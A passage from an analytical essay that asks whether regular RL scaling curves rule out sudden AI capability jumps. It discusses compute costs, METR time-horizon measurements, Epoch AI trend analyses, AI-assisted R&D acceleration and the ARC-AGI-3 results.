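Another objection is that RL and thinking are not really substitutes. One reader asked whether xAI could have matched Grok 4's results by letting the pre-RL version think for 100 times as long. Presumably it could not, because a model gains from extra thinking only up to a point, and RL moves that point. Ruiloba Portilla's data show the same limit for training compute in general. Scores level off at some number of tokens, and models trained with more compute level off higher. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more thinking is often more efficient than RL for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, but adds that RL lets models solve tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before.

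Ord accepts that RL makes long thinking useful, and thinks most of RL's value comes from this. But he thinks it also makes the cost problem worse, because longer answers cost more every time the model is used. His critics agree with him about the mechanism but disagree about how much it costs.

Epoch AI expects these costs to fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, but each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. The real decline may be smaller, because small models trained to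 imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

Other estimates are higher and vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running one collection of benchmarks at a fixed score fell by a median factor of 73 per year. When he gave more weight to trends with less statistical noise, the figure rose to 32,000, mostly because of one expensive early model. It fell to 27 when he excluded the trend that included that model.

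Falling prices help most with abilities that already exist. Anyone who wants a new ability as soon as it appears still pays full price, and whether they will do so depends on what the work is worth to them. In the online discussion, Ord said that many consumers pay around $1 a day for AI. If a better model needed 1,000 times as much thinking, the same use would cost $1,000 a day. He thought most people would stop at about $10, which leaves room for one tenfold increase beyond any efficiency gains. Companies might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much for some work, such as programming, though he was sceptical.

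One counterargument is that longer thinking lets a model do bigger jobs, which people pay more for. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ben West asked Ord about OpenAI's claim that its compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. West reasoned that if a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, a model that needs more than twice the compute for it delivers less value per unit of compute, but he doubted that value scales so simply. Ord did not believe that compute was driving the revenue. He thought it more likely that higher revenue let OpenAI buy more compute, and he doubted that ten times the compute in one year would have brought in ten times the revenue.

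The relevant measure in this dispute is the cost of the model's work relative to a person's. Redwood Research argues that up to a certain length of task, an AI agent's token use grows in proportion to the time a person would need, so the AI's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost. Beyond that length, the model needs disproportionately more tokens. The threshold is higher for more capable models. If that is right, much of the growth in token bills reflects larger jobs and is not a burden, since the customer would also have paid a person more for them.

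### One or two cheap steps

Ord first forecast that RL had room for one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. In his November 2025 essay, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL compute. In February 2026 he expected about a tenfold increase before RL used as much compute as pretraining. He thought companies could then afford another, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor. He told West to expect appreciable slowing in 2027 or later, and not necessarily much in 2026.

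The figures from DeepSeek and Xiaomi fit the first part of this forecast. Their reinforcement learning is still below parity, at 10% to 17% of pretraining. One more tenfold increase would bring it to parity or slightly past it and roughly double what the companies spend on training. The next would multiply that spending by five or more. But Ord's forecast was mainly about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the only figures for any of them are outside estimates for Google. If those companies were close to parity in late 2025, as he believed, they may have already made the last cheap tenfold increase. If they were nearer to Xiaomi's share, they had one left.

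## Whether a regular curve rules out a capability jump

As long as a model's score keeps rising by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in RL compute, the score can jump suddenly only if compute does too, so an unexpected jump is unlikely.

### The argument from regularity

The best evidence that a regular curve rules out a capability jump is a forecast by Khatri and colleagues, which held for the second half of their longest run. Most of the gain had already come by then, so the fitted sigmoid predicted no large rise, and none occurred.

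Compute is also hard to multiply quickly. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 30 points takes 100 times as much RL compute. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years. A developer that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining would have to multiply its whole training budget by about 50 to achieve that increase.

Progress in 2025 also supports the argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by how long a human expert takes to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls "reasonably compelling" arguments that greatly scaling up RL would bring the horizon to eight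 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Greenblatt concluded that progress had sped up somewhat, but that large increases in RL had not produced any very large jumps.

A regular curve can still be steep. On a sigmoid like ScaleRL's, a developer can get four-fifths of the total benefit from little more than a tenfold increase in compute, with performance following the curve throughout.

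A regular curve can also be a reason to expect dramatic results soon. Amodei told Patel that AI had advanced as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two, and that RL scales the same way as pretraining. He concluded from this steady progress that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was 90% likely within ten years.

### From compute to the calendar

A curve plotted against compute doesn't show how much scores will rise in a year. That depends on how fast compute grows.

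| Growth in RL compute | Tenfold increases per year | Points per year, at 15 per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every four months | 3 | 45 |
| Fourfold a year | 0.60 | 9 |
| Threefold a year | 0.48 | 7 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.40 | 6 |

The top row matches the step from o1 to o3, which took OpenAI four months. At that rate, a model that starts at 30% would reach the maximum score in about a year and a half. Someone who tracked scores only by date would see a jump, although the slope against compute had not changed.

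Epoch AI projected in 2025 that such growth could not last. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. At the slope in the table, annual gains would fall from 45 points to 9. Amodei had described the same temporary phase in a January 2025 essay. He wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

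The available figures for 2026 are close to the projected long-run rate, but they don't separate RL from other uses. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. RL compute can grow faster than any of these totals while a developer is still increasing the share of its compute that goes to RL, as DeepSeek and Xiaomi had room to do.

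Suppose a developer's RL compute is 10% of its pretraining compute. Its training budget grows fourfold a year, and it puts all the growth into RL while keeping pretraining constant. The first tenfold increase in RL compute requires 1.8 times the current budget, which takes about five months to reach. The second requires the budget to grow another 5.5-fold, which takes about 15 months. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points, the pace drops from about 35 points a year to about 12.

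A developer could also take compute from its own experiments. If the final training run normally gets a fifth of research and development compute, moving all of it to that run would give the run five times as much compute and add about 10 points. Epoch AI reasons that companies that copy the frontier should need fewer experiments and so have less compute to move, though three data points were inconclusive. Another source is compute that other companies now use. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world's total supply has grown, but Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, as their growth becomes tied to chip production.

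Progress can therefore be rapid over a calendar year even when the curve is regular, but a reallocation of this kind can happen only once. Someone who knew a developer's plans for RL compute could predict the rise. Outsiders usually don't know those plans, so the curve's regularity gives them little warning.

### From step accuracy to task length

A small rise in a score can mean a large rise in what a model can do. Suppose that one mistake ruins a task, and that the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps. It completes n steps with probability p^n. The length at which it succeeds half the time is therefore

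n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but lets the model handle tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which measures how long models can keep carrying out a synthetic task, is named for this mismatch. Returns may therefore be growing on long tasks even when they seem to shrink on short ones.

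If accuracy on each step rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the length of the tasks a model can complete can still jump suddenly. In this hypothetical example, step accuracy rises by three percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

| RL compute (units) | Step accuracy | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7 steps |
| 10 | 93% | 10 steps |
| 100 | 96% | 17 steps |
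| 1,000 | 99% | 69 steps |

The first tenfold increase in compute lengthens the tasks by less than half, while the last quadruples their length. But if accuracy levels off at 97%, the tasks never exceed 23 steps. The size of the jump depends on where accuracy levels off, which cannot be determined from the straight part of a curve.

Real errors are not independent, however. METR runs each model six times on every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result in all six runs. Success seems to depend mostly on whether the model can do that particular task, and much less on whether it slips along the way. A general improvement in step accuracy may therefore do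 little for the tasks the model always fails.

Models can also notice and repair their mistakes, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten errors before they do any harm. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so it can handle 693 steps instead of 69. If it learned to catch 99 out of 100, it could handle about 6,900. Error correction is therefore another skill in which a modest improvement can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. But an uncaught error can mislead the model later, because it keeps reading its own faulty work.

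Measured task lengths have grown quickly, though it is hard to find a clear break in the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one possible break. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

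At the 2025 rate of doubling, the horizon should have been about seven hours by then. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement fits both the old trend and a very large jump. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to distinguish between strong models, and for some of the longest, METR had only estimates of how long a human would take. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that correcting for errors in those times might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

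METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, reports that some capabilities have stayed on an exponential path and gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, gives a slightly faster growth rate of tenfold a year.

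Steady doubling is a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale, so it does not count as a jump there, but its practical effect can still feel like one. If a two-hour time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by 14 hours in the first year and 112 in the second. Someone waiting for a model that can do a week's work would notice little progress for a long time and then a lot at once.

### When the method changes

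Each RL curve describes one base model, one recipe and one set of problems. It cannot show what would happen if the developer replaced any of them, and a better base model can make the curve both higher and steeper. The move to RL was also a change of this kind, and nobody could have predicted it from a curve of pretraining compute.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether that change left a break in the record. It used four measures:

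- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the results of models from the following six months, added another observation and repeated the test.

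On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the capabilities index and other models gain 6. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on that index in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 in December, a three-month gain about equal to a year's gain at the slower rate. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison overstates the change. Even without correcting for size, a year's progress in three months is far smaller than the breaks in AI Impacts' historical survey that equalled a century of progress.

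The cause of the faster trend is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL, longer thinking and larger budgets for answering questions all arrived within a few months of each other. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so a gradual speed-up remains possible. In a separate search for the date of the break, Epoch AI found that the capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October. Either the April date is imprecise or something other than reasoning models started the acceleration.

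Scores on WeirdML show no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and recent RL training has not focused on that kind of work. The result fits the idea that RL mainly improves performance on the tasks developers train on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration.

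A defender of the regular curve can accept all this and argue that the new method brought one jump, after which progress followed a new straight line. The writer Gwern raised this possibility early on, in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. He wrote that unless o1-style training transferred to very different tasks, it might raise benchmark scores once, shock everyone, and then give way to "normal scaling". A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw this pattern in the 80% horizons, which rose rapidly as developers scaled up RL and returned to their earlier slope after o3. Epoch AI's results are consistent with a one-off jump but not with a return to the old slope.

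Gwern's comment also describes how the gains could continue. When a reasoning model solves a hard problem after many false starts, the developer can cut the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model then solves the problem with less thinking and can attempt harder ones. If this loop works well, each generation changes where the next one's RL curve starts, and a curve fitted to one generation is of little use for predicting the next.

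The most direct evidence that capabilities can grow faster than compute came in autumn 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

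*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80% of it. If METR is right, Anthropic's scores rose above what the earlier relationship between compute and capability predicted, and the excess built up gradually over a year.

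An invented example shows how annual gains can rise while every RL run stays regular. A developer's compute grows fourfold a year, which adds 9 points at the usual slope. Better recipes also triple the effective compute from each GPU-hour every year, which adds another 7. If AI assistance doubles the pace of those improvements, they multiply it by nine each year instead, which adds 14 points and raises the annual gain from 16 to 23. A curve fitted to any one run would still have the same slope.

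The size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most of the evidence comes from well-defined tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how it reached its conclusions.

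Even the shape of the change depends on which models one includes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI. With public models alone, he writes, one can argue for a single step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models make that account untenable, because the points then look like a faster trend. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a smaller change, forecasting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

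If a capability jump came from one unusually large training run, progress should return to its former rate afterward. If it came mainly from AI assistance, progress should keep accelerating as the assistance improves, unless something else becomes the bottleneck. We can't tell which explanation is right from an RL curve, because both concern what changes between runs.

### Sudden gains on single tests

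Even within one run, a smooth average score can hide a sudden gain on a particular skill, as in the DELTA programming experiments. A regular curve is therefore stronger evidence against a general jump in capability than against a jump in one kind of task. The average score is the wrong measure for concerns about a specific ability, such as breaking into computer networks.

The most striking example of a jump in 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted. Measured by calendar time, that is a rise of more than 69 percentage points in eight months.

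Whether the increase was also a jump relative to compute depends on the expected curve. The next table shows how much more compute a model would need to go from 1% to 70.3% on sigmoid curves that rise from 0% to 100%.

| Assumed curve | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid with B = 1.9, about as steep as ScaleRL's | 18 |
| Sigmoid with B = 1 | 230 |
| Straight line with 15 points per tenfold increase | About 40,000 |
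| Sigmoid with B = 0.4, about as steep as OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 | About 800,000 |

If the relevant compute had grown a thousandfold between the two results, the November score would be lower than expected under the first two curves and a large jump under the last two. The March scores cannot show which curve applies, because results close to zero contain almost no information about the slope.

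To settle the matter, OpenAI and the developers of the March models would have to disclose how much RL compute each model received, how much thinking it did during the test, and whether its training included similar environments. The last point matters because OpenAI had tuned o3 for the first ARC-AGI test. The test setup also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so about 30 points depended on how the evaluators ran it. Without those disclosures, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of very fast progress, but it doesn't show whether the log-linear pattern held.

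The same models have barely begun to improve on other kinds of work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to check. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said that such shortfalls on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

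A count of useful results can hide steady improvement, though. If a model's designs gradually improve but none is good enough to use, the count stays at zero until the best ones pass the threshold, and then it may climb fast. This may be happening in evaluation design, where METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

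Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. If so, the regular curves for mathematics and code might also help forecast work that depends on judgment. But Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. There is no regular curve for such work yet, so we can't use one to predict a jump or rule one out.
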